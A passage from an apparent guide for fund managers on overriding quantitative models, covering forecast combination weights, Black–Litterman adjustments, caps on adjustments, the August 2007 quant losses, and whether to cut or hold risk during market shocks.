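A manager who has a good reason to doubt a forecast still has to decide how far to move it. Suppose the model forecasts an alpha of 2 percent for the pump maker over the next year, and the manager expects −3 percent. In the $1 billion fund from the earlier example, entering −3 percent would make the optimiser sell the whole $15 million holding and short another $28 million of shares. Lowering the forecast to 1 percent instead would make it sell only $3 million.

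A smaller adjustment is usually better. When the model has missed something, the rest of its information can still be useful, and the manager's figure is also an estimate that could be wrong.

### Weighting two forecasts

*The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) showed with airline passenger data that a combination of two forecasts can be more accurate than either one. The paper's rule for combining forecasts depends on the typical sizes of the model's error (σ₁) and the manager's error (σ₂), and on the correlation between the two errors (ρ). An error here is the gap between a forecast and the true expected alpha, so it excludes the luck in a year's return. The rule assumes that neither forecast is too high or too low on average.

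If the model gets a weight of *w* and the manager gets the remaining 1 − *w*, the average squared error of the combined forecast is:

*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂

The weight on the model that makes this as small as possible is:

*w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the model forecasts 2 percent and the manager forecasts −3 percent, and their typical errors are 4 and 8 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, the model's weight is 64 / (16 + 64), or 0.8, and the combined forecast is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3), or 1 percent. The manager's typical error is twice the model's, but the manager gets a quarter of the model's weight because the formula uses squared errors.

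If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the model's weight is (64 − 16) / (80 − 32), or 1, and the manager's is zero. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats each forecast as an average of many equally useful facts, which makes the reason easier to see. Suppose the model uses 100 facts and the manager uses 25. Averaging four times as many facts halves the error, which matches the model's error of 4 and the manager's error of 8. If the two have no facts in common, the manager supplies 25 of the 125 facts and should get a weight of one-fifth. If all 25 of the manager's facts are already among the model's 100, the correlation between the errors is exactly 0.5, and the manager disagrees with the model only because the manager has fewer facts.

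The last column below shows what happens if the manager assumes the errors are unrelated and always gives the model a weight of 0.8.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the model | Combined forecast | Typical error | Typical error with a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.0% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.4% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 3.25% | 3.7 | 4.5 |

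In the bottom row, the manager tends to make larger versions of the model's mistakes, so the formula moves the forecast away from the manager's view. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that both weights are positive only if the correlation is below the smaller error divided by the larger one, which is 0.5 here. A firm would need a very reliable estimate of the correlation before using a negative weight, so giving the manager's view a weight of zero is safer.

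The formula also shows when a manager should replace the model's forecast almost completely. If a takeover bid raises the model's error to 40 points while the manager's stays at 8, the weight on the manager's own forecast rises to 96 percent.

Averaging is the wrong way to combine two independent warnings about a rare event. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. After one flag, a patient has a 6.5 percent chance of having the disease, but after two independent flags the chance is 83 percent. If a model and a manager have separate reasons to suspect fraud at a company, the manager should be more worried than either reason alone would justify.

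### Why the best weights are hard to find

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that weights that are optimal in theory often do worse in practice than a simple average. Claeskens and colleagues explain that a forecaster has to estimate the weights, and errors in those estimates make the combined forecast less accurate. In the pump maker example with unrelated errors, suppose the firm's estimates of the model's weight average the correct 0.8. If they typically miss by more than 0.2, the combined forecast will still be less accurate than the model alone.

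Share prices make such misses likely. The pump maker's actual return can easily differ from even a perfect forecast by 25 points in a year, which adds the same error to both forecasts. Measured against actual returns, the model's typical error would be about 25.3 points and the manager's about 26.2, with a correlation of 0.94. The right weight on the model is still 0.8, but the firm has to estimate it from two almost identical error records. If it measured the correlation as 0.965 instead of 0.94, it would give the manager no weight.

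A simple average avoids this problem but assumes that the two forecasts are about equally good. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and concludes that equal weights are hard to beat, although how well they work depends partly on the relative sizes of the forecasts' errors. For the pump maker, equal weights would raise the typical error from the model's 4 points to about 4.5. If the two forecasts' errors are unrelated, a simple average beats the model alone only when the manager's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the model's.

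Bates and Granger also suggested ignoring the correlation and weighting each forecast by its past accuracy. *Forecast combinations* reports that later studies found this worked better than estimating correlations. But the table shows that this method gives the manager too much influence when the manager and the model rely on the same information. A firm may not be able to measure that overlap precisely, but it can ask the manager which facts the model lacks.

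### Counting the same information twice

Amin and colleagues analyse people who treat a model's advice as independent of what they already know. In the pump maker example, a manager who does this always uses a weight of 0.2. The combined forecast is then more accurate than the model's only if the model uses fewer than about 16 of the manager's 25 facts.

In this analysis, a weak AI system can make a person's decisions worse when the overlap is moderate. When the overlap is large, leaving the decision to either the person or the system is always better than giving the person the system's advice. These results are theoretical and assume that people ignore the overlap completely, so they don't show how often managers make that mistake.

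If a fund starts feeding news reports into its model, the overlap grows, so opinions the manager forms by reading the news should get less weight.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) showed people online an algorithm's predictions of demand for 20 products and asked them to make their own. Participants tended to average their prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. This raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

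Suppose a manager always gives their own forecast a weight of 0.2, and that for each of two small companies the model's forecast return is 2 percent and the manager's is −3 percent. For the first company, the manager has only reread accounts that the model already uses, so the forecast should stay at 2 percent. For the second, the manager has found a published court ruling that is missing from the model's data and that few investors have noticed. If the manager is confident that the ruling will lower the return by 5 points, the forecast should fall to about −3 percent. The fixed weight gives 1 percent for both companies, which changes the first forecast too much and the second too little.

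Showing participants which features the algorithm used reduced their error by 25 percent, even when its workings stayed hidden. In another experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced the error by 34 percent by steering people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. The participants weren't fund managers and didn't have to beat a market, but a fund can easily copy the method. The manager names the fact the model is missing, estimates its effect on the return and adds that to the model's forecast, instead of writing a complete rival forecast. If the manager's past estimates of such effects were typically twice as large as they should have been, the firm can halve the new one.

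### Applying one view to a whole portfolio

News about the pump maker may also matter for the fund's other holdings. Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed a formula at Goldman Sachs for spreading an investor's opinions across a portfolio. Goldman Sachs (1991) describes the first version, from a year earlier, as a way to manage bond portfolios. It starts from the returns that would make investors as a whole willing to hold the market as it is. Kolm, Ritter and Simonian (2021), in *Black-Litterman and Beyond*, point out that the formula also works with other starting forecasts, as long as their uncertainty follows a normal distribution. A fund can therefore start from its own model's forecasts:

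μ = π + CP′(PCP′ + Ω)⁻¹(q − Pπ)

The symbols stand for:

- π, the model's forecasts, with one for each stock.
- C, a matrix (a grid of numbers) that describes how uncertain those forecasts are. The diagonal holds the squared error for each stock, and the other entries show how far the errors for two stocks go together.
- P, a matrix that identifies the stocks in each of the manager's views, with one row per view and one column per stock. With three stocks, the row for a view on the first one alone is 1, 0, 0. The row for a view that the first will beat the second is 1, −1, 0. P′ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped.
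- q, the return the manager expects in each view.
- Ω, a matrix that describes how uncertain the views are, with their squared errors on the diagonal.
- μ, the new forecasts.

The raised −1 means the inverse of a matrix, the matrix equivalent of division. The last bracket, q − Pπ, is the difference between the manager's forecast and the model's. For a single stock, the formula gives the same answer as the Bates–Granger rule with unrelated errors: 2 + 16 / (16 + 64) × (−3 − 2) = 1 percent.

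Now suppose the fund can hold the pump maker, a valve maker that supplies the same factories, and a supermarket chain. The model's forecasts are 2, 1.5 and 1 percent, each with a typical error of 4 percentage points. Black and Litterman assumed that the errors of two forecasts have the same correlation as the two returns. If the pump and valve makers' returns have a correlation of 0.5, the entry in C that links them is 0.5 × 4 × 4, or 8. The supermarket chain's return is uncorrelated with the other two, so the entries that link it to them are zero.

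The manager's view is still −3 percent for the pump maker, with an error of 8. The valve maker's forecast therefore changes by 8 / 80 × (−5), or −0.5 points. The table compares this result with that of lowering the pump maker's forecast to 1 percent by hand. Each stock has a volatility of 25 percent, and the weights ignore trading costs.

| | Pump maker | Valve maker | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|---|
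| Model's forecast | 2% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Black–Litterman forecast | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Weight from the model's forecasts | 1.67% | 0.67% | 1% |
| Weight after changing the pump forecast by hand | 0.33% | 1.33% | 1% |
| Weight from the Black–Litterman forecasts | 0.67% | 0.67% | 1% |

After the manual change, the optimiser doubles the holding in the valve maker. The valve maker's forecast hasn't changed, and owning fewer pump shares leaves more room for similar risks. But if the manager is worried about demand from factories, buying more of the valve maker adds to the risk the manager wanted to reduce. The Black–Litterman forecasts avoid this because the valve maker's lower forecast exactly offsets the extra room for risk.

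*The Intuition Behind Black-Litterman Model Portfolios* (He and Litterman, 1999) illustrates the same point with an investor who expects German shares to beat French and British shares by 5 percent a year. When the investor adjusts the three forecasts by hand, an ordinary optimiser also changes the holdings in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States, although the investor has no view on those countries. With the Black–Litterman forecasts and no other limits on the portfolio, only the three European holdings change.

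A related holding should move only if the manager's reason applies to it. If the pump maker faces a lawsuit over its own accounts, the valve maker's forecast shouldn't fall. The standard formula would lower it anyway, because C reflects how the two companies' returns usually move together, not why the manager is worried. The manager could add a second view that keeps the valve maker's forecast at 1.5 percent, or the firm could set the entry in C that links the two companies to zero for that adjustment.

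The formula also assumes that the errors in the manager's views are unrelated to those in the starting forecasts, so it doesn't prevent double counting. He and Litterman show that a view has no effect if it matches the model's forecast. But suppose the model forecasts 2 percent, and the manager expects 5 percent because of strong results already included in that forecast. The formula raises the forecast to 2.6 percent, even though the manager has no new information.

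Entering one worry as two views causes a similar problem. If the manager expects −3 percent for both the pump maker and the valve maker because of the same fear about factories, treating the views as independent lowers the pump maker's forecast to about 0.7 percent instead of 1 percent. The firm can avoid this by entering the correlation between the views in Ω.

### Confidence levels and the optimiser

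The formula requires a number for the manager's uncertainty, which the manager may have little basis for choosing. In most of their examples, He and Litterman make a view as uncertain as the starting forecast, which moves the forecast halfway to the manager's view. This is convenient for demonstrating the method but would be a poor default for the pump maker. The manager would in effect be claiming an error of 4 points, and the new forecast would be −0.5 percent. If the true error is 8 points, the combined forecast is less accurate than the model's alone.

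Understating confidence is safer than overstating it. If the manager's true error is 8 points, entering 16 gives the combined forecast a typical error of 3.8 points, which is still better than the model's 4, while entering 4 raises the typical error to 4.5. People seem more likely to overstate their confidence. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people made too little use of an AI system's predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information.

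Even a well-judged change to a forecast can lead to an extreme trade. In an example from Guangliang He and Robert Litterman, an investor first expects a 7 percent return in each of seven countries, then raises the forecast for Germany by 2.5 points and lowers those for France and Britain by 2.5 points each. The optimiser's new portfolio has a short position in French shares equal to 94.8 percent of the portfolio's value. Part of the problem is the starting point, because expecting equal returns from markets with different risks already produces odd portfolios.

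Optimisers react most strongly to a changed forecast when two holdings are close substitutes. If the pump and valve makers had a correlation of 0.9, lowering only the pump maker's forecast by 1 point would make the optimiser sell $53 million of pump shares and buy $47 million of valve shares. With the Black–Litterman forecasts, it would sell $10 million of pump shares and make no trade in valve shares. Managers who adjust forecasts should therefore check all the resulting trades before approving the change.

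### Capping each adjustment

A firm that can't estimate its manager's accuracy can limit how far the manager may move any forecast, which avoids having to guess a confidence level. With a cap of 1 percentage point, the manager who expects −3 percent for the pump maker can lower the model's forecast from 2 to 1 percent.

The table compares several rules, assuming normally distributed errors with a typical size of 4 points for the model and 8 for the manager. Under a rule with a cap, the manager moves the forecast to his or her own figure, or as far toward it as the cap allows. When the correlation between the model's and manager's errors is 0.5, the manager's forecast adds no information to the model's.

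| Rule | Typical error if errors are unrelated | Typical error if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the model's forecast | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Give the manager a weight of 0.2 | 3.58 | 4.23 |
| Give both equal weight | 4.47 | 5.29 |
| Let the manager move it by up to 1 point | 3.75 | 4.11 |
| Let the manager move it by up to 4 points | 4.15 | 5.22 |
| Always use the manager's forecast | 8.00 | 8.00 |

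The 1-point cap achieves more than half of the possible improvement when the manager has new information, and does little harm when the manager has none. The 4-point cap is too loose to help in either case. When their errors are unrelated, the manager and the model disagree by more than 1 point about 91 percent of the time, so the tighter cap reduces most of the manager's opinions to a 1-point adjustment up or down. This helps if the manager can judge the direction of an adjustment but not its size.

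This kind of arithmetic supports caps more than fund records do. The 5 to 10 percent discretion in the survey by Fabozzi and colleagues was a share of the investment process, not a limit on how far a forecast could move.

A cap also restricts managers most when they know the most, as the sales planners in the study by Fildes and colleagues probably did when they made large adjustments. A firm could let a manager exceed the cap if they write down the fact the model is missing and its estimated effect, and a colleague checks both. Correcting a wrong input is part of overseeing the model, so it shouldn't count towards the cap.

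The firm needs to limit how far an adjustment can change each holding as well as each forecast, since a 1-point change to a forecast could cause the $53 million sale in the example above. It also needs to limit the combined effect of adjustments that share a reason, because 300 small changes made for fear of a recession amount to one large bet.

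## Cutting risk or holding on during a market shock

Cutting a whole portfolio during a market shock is probably the largest bet a manager will ever make against a model. A manager who agrees with all of the model's forecasts may still make it, for fear that lenders or clients will force the fund to sell before its positions recover.

### How sound models lose money together

Model-driven funds often hold similar shares because their researchers study the same past data and find the same patterns. "Quants are all children of Fama and French," one person told Fabozzi and colleagues. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French are economists whose 1993 paper helped popularise buying shares that look cheap relative to the company's accounts. Many funds also buy their risk models from the same few suppliers.

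Borrowing makes this overlap dangerous. Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital, owns $400 million of shares and has sold another $400 million short. Its positions total eight times its capital, a leverage of 8 to 1. Another fund with the same positions then needs cash quickly. It sells the shares both funds own, which pushes their prices down, and buys back the shares both have shorted, which pushes those prices up.

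If each side moves 1.5 percent against the first fund, it loses $12 million. It now has $88 million of capital supporting $800 million of positions, or about 9.1 to 1. To get back to 8 to 1, it has to close $96 million of positions, and those trades move prices further in the same direction. A third fund with similar holdings then has the same problem.

These positions can lose money even when the model behind them is sound. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes a hypothetical strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and shorts those with even ones. If several large funds used it and one had to close its positions quickly, they would all lose money, whatever the strategy usually earned.

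### August 2007, day by day

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful quantitative stock funds suffered the worst losses in their history. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy on American shares. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts an equal value of those that did better. It makes money when prices reverse and loses money when they keep moving the same way, as they do while a large fund is selling off its holdings.

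The last column of the table shows what $100 of capital at Monday's close would have become if the fund had kept its leverage constant at 8 to 1 and paid no trading costs.

| Day | Return without leverage | Return at 8 to 1 | Capital at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | About +0.5% | About +2.0% | $100.0 |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.4 |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.6 |
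| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.9 |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | $92.6 |

Without leverage, a fund lost 0.43 percent over the whole week. With 8 to 1 leverage, a fund that kept its positions at a fixed dollar size lost 1.72 percent, and one that scaled them to its shrinking capital each day lost 5.52 percent.

Khandani and Lo chose leverage of 8 to 1 because the strategy had become much less profitable. Its average daily return fell from 0.57 percent in 1998 to 0.15 percent in 2006, so a fund needed almost four times as much leverage to earn the same return. They argue that real funds had similarly raised their leverage as profits fell.

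Several clues suggest forced selling. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the losses began, and no market news explained the losses. Prices then reversed within days, which would be unlikely if investors had learned something new about the companies. Losses were worse than average among companies worth a few hundred million dollars, which were probably the most attractive to such funds because smaller companies were too hard to trade and larger ones offered too little profit. Khandani and Lo suspect that a bank's trading desk or a fund with several strategies had lost money on mortgages and sold the shares it could sell most easily. They stress that this explanation is tentative and based on indirect evidence.

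Their follow-up paper, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, used records of individual transactions and found two earlier bursts of selling, one on the morning of 1 August and the other from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on Monday 6 August. The simulated strategy made money that Monday, so a manager who watched only daily returns would have had no warning.

Khandani and Lo's returns can also be used to calculate what cutting risk would have done. The next table assumes the fund halves its positions at the close of one day and keeps them at half size.

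| When the fund halves its positions | Capital on Thursday | Capital on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $74.9 | $92.6 |
| Tuesday's close | $84.8 | $94.9 |
| Wednesday's close | $79.7 | $89.2 |
| Thursday's close | $74.9 | $83.8 |

Only the Tuesday cut beats holding, and trading costs would remove most of its advantage. Halving positions at 8 to 1 leverage means trading $4 for every $1 of capital, so a cost of 0.5 percent per dollar traded takes 2 percent of the capital. That would reduce the $94.9 to about $93.0. A loss as bad as Tuesday's would also occur by chance about once or twice a year, so a manager who cut after every such day would often have paid trading costs for no benefit.

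### What managers did in 2007

Khandani and Lo believe many funds cut their positions on Wednesday and Thursday, which added to the losses and made them miss part of Friday's rebound. According to press reports they quote, Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30 percent in a week, and a Highbridge fund was down 18 percent for the month by Wednesday. These figures don't show how much of the loss came from cutting. The following Monday, Goldman and outside investors put $3 billion into the Goldman fund. New capital lowers leverage without any selling, but few funds can raise it that quickly.

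The best-known intervention was at Renaissance Technologies, the American firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. Its fund for outside investors had lost 8.7 percent in August by the 9th, when Simons wrote to them, according to Katherine Burton's *Renaissance Technologies Hedge Fund Declines 8.7% in August*. He blamed "a large wave of de-leveraging" by similar funds. Medallion, the firm's fund for its own staff, was also losing heavily.

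Simons then had the firm sell shares until the market steadied, according to Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019), an article about Zuckerman's 2019 biography of Simons. When the funds became profitable again, some staff complained that they would have made more if he hadn't overridden the system. Simons replied, "I'd make the same decision again."

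The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* (2016) reproduces a different account, based on unnamed insiders. In that version, Medallion lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, in a few days, and executives were about to sell when the market rebounded. They supposedly learned not to interfere with the models. Zuckerman's account is probably more reliable on whether Renaissance sold, because he interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and spent over ten hours with Simons.

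Medallion's 85.9 percent gain in 2007 doesn't show that Simons was right, because the fund would probably have had an excellent year either way. Judging his decision would require a shadow portfolio that followed the model without the override, and an estimate of how close the lenders were to withdrawing their money. The staff's complaint suggests that the override cost the fund money, but neither account gives a figure.

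### Working out whether to hold or cut

Suppose a fund has fallen from $100 million to $80 million in a few days. The manager can hold every position or pay 2 percent of capital to halve them all. For simplicity, assume the model's full portfolio will next either gain 18 percent or lose 20 percent.

| Decision | After a rebound | After a further fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | $94.4 million | $64.0 million |
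| Halve the positions | $85.5 million | $70.6 million |
| Hold, if a further fall triggers forced sales | $94.4 million | $50.0 million |

Let *M* be the gain that cutting misses in a rebound, and *S* the amount that cutting saves in a further fall. Holding gives the higher average result when the probability of a rebound, *p*, satisfies:

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *M*)

Without forced sales, *S* is $6.6 million and *M* is $8.9 million, so holding has the better expected result if the chance of a rebound is above about 42 percent. If a further fall would lead lenders to demand repayment and the forced sales would leave $50 million, *S* rises to $20.6 million and the chance of a rebound must be above about 70 percent.

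A manager can rarely estimate the chance of a rebound well enough to use either threshold with confidence. But a manager who has no idea which way prices will go can reasonably start by assuming that the portfolio's expected return is zero, which puts the chance of a rebound at about 53 percent. That is high enough to justify holding if there is no threat of forced sales, but much too low if there is. The decision then depends mostly on the fund's borrowing terms and its clients' right to withdraw, which the manager can check.

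Forced sales matter even when they aren't certain. If a further fall would trigger them one time in four, the threshold is about 53 percent, so a manager with no view would have little reason to prefer either choice. If halving the positions cost 5 percent of capital, as it might when few people want to buy, the thresholds would drop to about 28 percent without forced sales and 61 percent with them.

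These thresholds give every dollar equal weight. A fund that aims for the highest long-run growth should instead compare the average logarithms of the outcomes, which gives more weight to large losses and raises the thresholds to about 50 and 78 percent.

Simons's reasoning fits this calculation. In a podcast interview with Barry Ritholtz (2019), Zuckerman said Simons expected the models to make money in a crisis but worried about surviving. Renaissance sometimes borrowed ten times its capital or more, and nervous banks could have reduced their lending. CFA Institute's review of Zuckerman's book instead describes "panicked sales" and a loss of faith in the system. Panic may have played a part. But a manager who still trusts the model and puts the chance of a rebound at 65 percent can reasonably cut risk if another fall would force sales.

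Besides holding everything or selling half, the manager can make a smaller cut. Suppose the lenders would step in if the fund's capital fell below $65 million. Cutting positions by a tenth would leave $65.3 million after a 20 percent fall and $92.6 million after a rebound. Holding everything is better than this small cut only if the chance of a rebound is above about 89 percent. But the small cut leaves almost no room for a larger fall. To stay above $65 million through a 30 percent fall, the fund would have to cut positions by about 43 percent. The manager should therefore base the size of the cut on how large a fall the fund needs to survive.

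### March 2020, April 2025 and November 2026

A manager who looked only at the size of the loss could not have told the market shocks of 2020 and 2025 apart. The S&P 500 closed 19 percent below its last peak on 11 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and on 8 April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of America's imports. In 2020 the index fell another 18 percent by 23 March, and it took until early June to climb 18 percent above its 11 March level. In 2025 it rose 9.5 percent on 9 April, when Trump paused most of the new tariffs, and was up 18 percent within five weeks.

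A fund without debts could have held on through both. In 2020, a fund with nervous lenders might have had to sell near the bottom, even if its manager was right that prices would recover. The index is only a rough guide to model-driven funds, because many of them short about as much as they buy.

Bridgewater held its positions in March 2020. Its founder, Ray Dalio, told the Financial Times that month that the firm had felt it had no edge in trading the virus, but that "in retrospect we should have cut all risk." Its flagship fund had lost about 20 percent by then, and finished the year down about 13 percent. Dalio was speaking about a week before the market's low, and might have judged the decision less harshly in August, when the S&P 500 was back at a record. The year-end figure doesn't show whether cutting risk would have been better.

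Funds faced the same decision in autumn 2026, when shares linked to artificial intelligence fell sharply. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* lists crowded technology positions among the causes of October's losses. In the first week of November, equity hedge funds cut risk at the fastest pace in more than a decade, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*.

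Those cuts didn't prevent further losses. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* reports that funds lost more than 3 percent on average in the week to 20 November, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 10 percent. By then, stock funds that both buy and short had cut their net exposure (purchases minus short sales) to about its April 2025 level. They would presumably have lost more that week with larger positions. But these industry averages don't show how many of the cuts were overrides.

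Much of the selling came from models following their rules. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, citing a Bloomberg report, says that volatility-control funds had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October. These funds hold less when prices swing more. If such a fund aims for 10 percent volatility and the market's volatility rises from 10 to 20 percent, the model halves its position. A manager who then halves it again in response to the same volatility is left with a quarter of the original position. A manager should therefore find out what the model is about to sell before cutting anything.

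### What to cut and how to return

**Cutting everything in proportion** suits a fund whose main problem is its total borrowing. It is quick and keeps the model's purchases and short sales in balance. However, it shrinks positions that are causing no trouble, and selling rarely traded shares can be very expensive. The simplest way to rebuild the positions is to follow a schedule fixed at the time of the cut, such as reversing a quarter of the cut each week for four weeks. The manager would postpone a step only if another fall could still trigger forced sales.

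Cutting only the crowded or hard-to-sell positions addresses the danger more directly, but managers can't see what other funds hold. A useful warning sign is that the shares a fund owns are falling while the ones it has shorted are rising, across many industries and without any news. The fund should then reduce both sides together, because selling only the shares it owns would leave it betting on a fall in the market. Selling hard-to-sell positions in a panic is costly, but selling everything else first leaves the fund with little it can turn into cash. The manager can start rebuilding when the two sides stop losing money at the same time. The model may recommend larger positions than before because forced selling has made the shares look cheap, so it makes sense to return to the old size first.

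Stopping new trades costs nothing at first and keeps the model from buying more of what other funds are dumping. Khandani and Lo's strategy tends to buy such shares, because the further a share has just fallen, the more of it the strategy buys the next day. But a freeze also prevents the model from reducing risk, and the portfolio soon goes out of date. Zuckerman told Ritholtz that Renaissance typically held its positions for about two days. The simulated strategy earned its 5.92 percent on Friday with positions based on Thursday's prices, so a fund that had frozen its portfolio on Wednesday would have held different positions. A freeze should expire after a day or two unless someone renews it. When it ends, the manager should rerun the model instead of sending the delayed orders.

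Doing nothing is a good default for a fund that borrows little and whose clients can't leave at short notice. It avoids trading costs and the need to decide when to return. Hu and colleagues found that funds gained more from agreeing with machine-learning forecasts when markets were volatile, which gives this default some support. But they studied mutual funds, which usually borrow little, so their result is weaker evidence for a fund leveraged 8 to 1.

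The hard part of cutting positions is restoring them afterward. In August 2007, a fund that halved its positions at Wednesday's close and restored them at Thursday's close would have ended the week with about $98.6 before trading costs, compared with $92.6 if it had held its positions. But its manager would have had to double the positions at the end of the week's worst day.

A fund that waits to buy back until prices return to the level at which it sold is guaranteed a loss, even though waiting feels safer. If the fund with $80 million sells half its positions and later buys them back at the same prices, it pays the 2 percent cost twice and ends up with about $76.8 million. However far prices fall in between, the fund benefits only if it buys before they recover.

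Waiting for calm can also mean missing the best days, which often come while markets are still volatile. Two such days, 10 August 2007 and 9 April 2025, came within days of heavy losses. In late November 2026, trend-following funds were still betting against American shares although prices had begun to recover, and Goldman Sachs expected them to sell another $68 billion worldwide within five trading days. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff* describes investors as hesitant to rebuild their positions. Models can make this mistake on their own. Renaissance told clients in 2020 that its funds for outside investors had hedged too little during the crash and too much during the rebound.

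### Limits fixed in advance and decisions made on the day

A firm that fixes a loss limit in advance can choose it calmly and test it on past data, though the test may show that the limit would have done harm. Suppose the fund in Khandani and Lo's simulation had a rule to halve its positions at the end of any day on which its loss since Monday exceeded a limit. With a 10 percent limit, it would have cut on Wednesday and finished the week with $89.2. With a 20 percent limit, it would have cut on Thursday and finished with $83.8. A 30 percent limit would not have been triggered, and the fund would have finished with $92.6. The 20 percent limit would have done the most damage because it would have made the fund sell just before the rebound.

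One week can't show which limit is best, and in a different week the losses might have continued. But it does illustrate a general problem with loss limits. They make a fund sell after prices have moved against it, and if many funds have similar limits, one fund's sales can push another over its limit. Khandani and Lo think this happened on the Wednesday and Thursday.

A manager who decides on the day can consider things that a loss limit doesn't reflect, such as a lender's promise not to call in its loans or a large client's plan to withdraw. But the manager has to decide while frightened and short of time, and may find it easier to justify selling than buying back.

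Before any shock, a firm can set the loss that triggers a review, the largest cut in risk one person may order, and the schedule for reversing the cut. During the shock, the manager would decide only whether forced sales are a real threat and how large a cut would prevent them. To make that decision, the manager needs an up-to-date record of how far the firm's capital can fall before each lender can demand money, and how soon clients can withdraw theirs. Losses that build up over months need a different review, because the model itself may have stopped working.

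The most useful limit may be on leverage in normal times. At 4 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, the simulated fund would have had $86.9 on Thursday and $97.2 on Friday without cutting anything, which is better than every outcome in the table of cuts. But it would have earned roughly half as much in ordinary weeks. Khandani and Lo point out that competition makes this hard to accept, because a fund that borrows less than its rivals will look worse until the next shock.

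## Telling a run of losses from a broken model

A model with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.7 and a volatility of 10 percent earns an average of 7 percentage points a year more than cash. If its returns follow a normal distribution, it earns less than cash in about 24 percent of years and 11 percent of three-year periods. A worthless model, which only matches cash on average, earns less than cash half the time.

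Suppose a manager starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the model is worthless. By Bayes' theorem, that chance rises to about 34 percent after one losing year and to only about 53 percent after a losing three-year period.

### How long returns take to give an answer

The time a firm needs to tell a working model from a broken one depends on the gap between their Sharpe ratios:

*T* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) / (*S*₁ − *S*₀))²

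Here *T* is the number of years, *S*₁ is the Sharpe ratio if the model works, and *S*₀ is the ratio if it is broken. *z*₁ sets the false alarm rate, which is how often a working model fails the test, and *z*₂ sets the detection rate, which is how often a broken model fails it. For 5 percent false alarms and 80 percent detection, the normal distribution gives *z*₁ = 1.645 and *z*₂ = 0.842. With Sharpe ratios of 0.7 and 0, *T* is ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.7)², or about 12.6 years.

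The wait is long because a Sharpe ratio measured over *T* years typically differs from the true one by about 1/√*T*, which is still 0.28 after 12.6 years. If the firm decided after three years, with the same rate of false alarms, it would catch only a third of worthless models. If the model had weakened to a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 instead of 0, the wait would be about 39 years.

The formula assumes that returns are independent from one period to the next, that volatility is constant and that the firm runs a single test at the end. A more exact error formula by the economist Andrew Lo, which the French quantitative firm CFM cites, is √((1 + *S*²/2)/*T*). It lengthens the wait to about 14.6 years with yearly returns but barely changes it with monthly or daily returns.

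The formula also assumes that the model was either sound or worthless for the whole period. If a model worked for eight years and then stopped, its measured Sharpe ratio three years later would still be about 0.5. Testing only the last three years avoids this problem, but a manager who picks those years because they were bad will too often conclude that a sound model is broken.

### Comparing a drawdown with its simulated distribution

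A drawdown starts at the portfolio's last peak, so earlier gains can't hide recent losses. In *Drawdowns*, Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues (2020) argue that rules based on drawdowns are particularly useful for detecting managers who have lost their ability to outperform. The possible causes they list are changes in the market, more competition, staff turnover and too much money in the fund.

The test has four steps:

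1. Write down the Sharpe ratio and volatility that the firm expected before the losses began.
2. Have a computer generate thousands of possible return histories with those properties, each as long as the model's live record.
3. Record the largest drawdown in each history.
4. Count how many of the simulated drawdowns are deeper than the real one.

If only a few of the simulated drawdowns are deeper than the actual one, the losses are unusual for a working model. Landolfi (2026) ran such simulations for normally distributed returns in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*. The table shows some of the results, converted to a model with 10 percent volatility. The first figure in each cell is the median worst drawdown, and the second is the level that one working model in ten exceeds.

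| True Sharpe ratio | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.0%, 15.7% | 14.5%, 24.5% | 17.8%, 29.6% |
| 1.0 | 7.7%, 13.2% | 11.6%, 18.9% | 13.7%, 21.6% |

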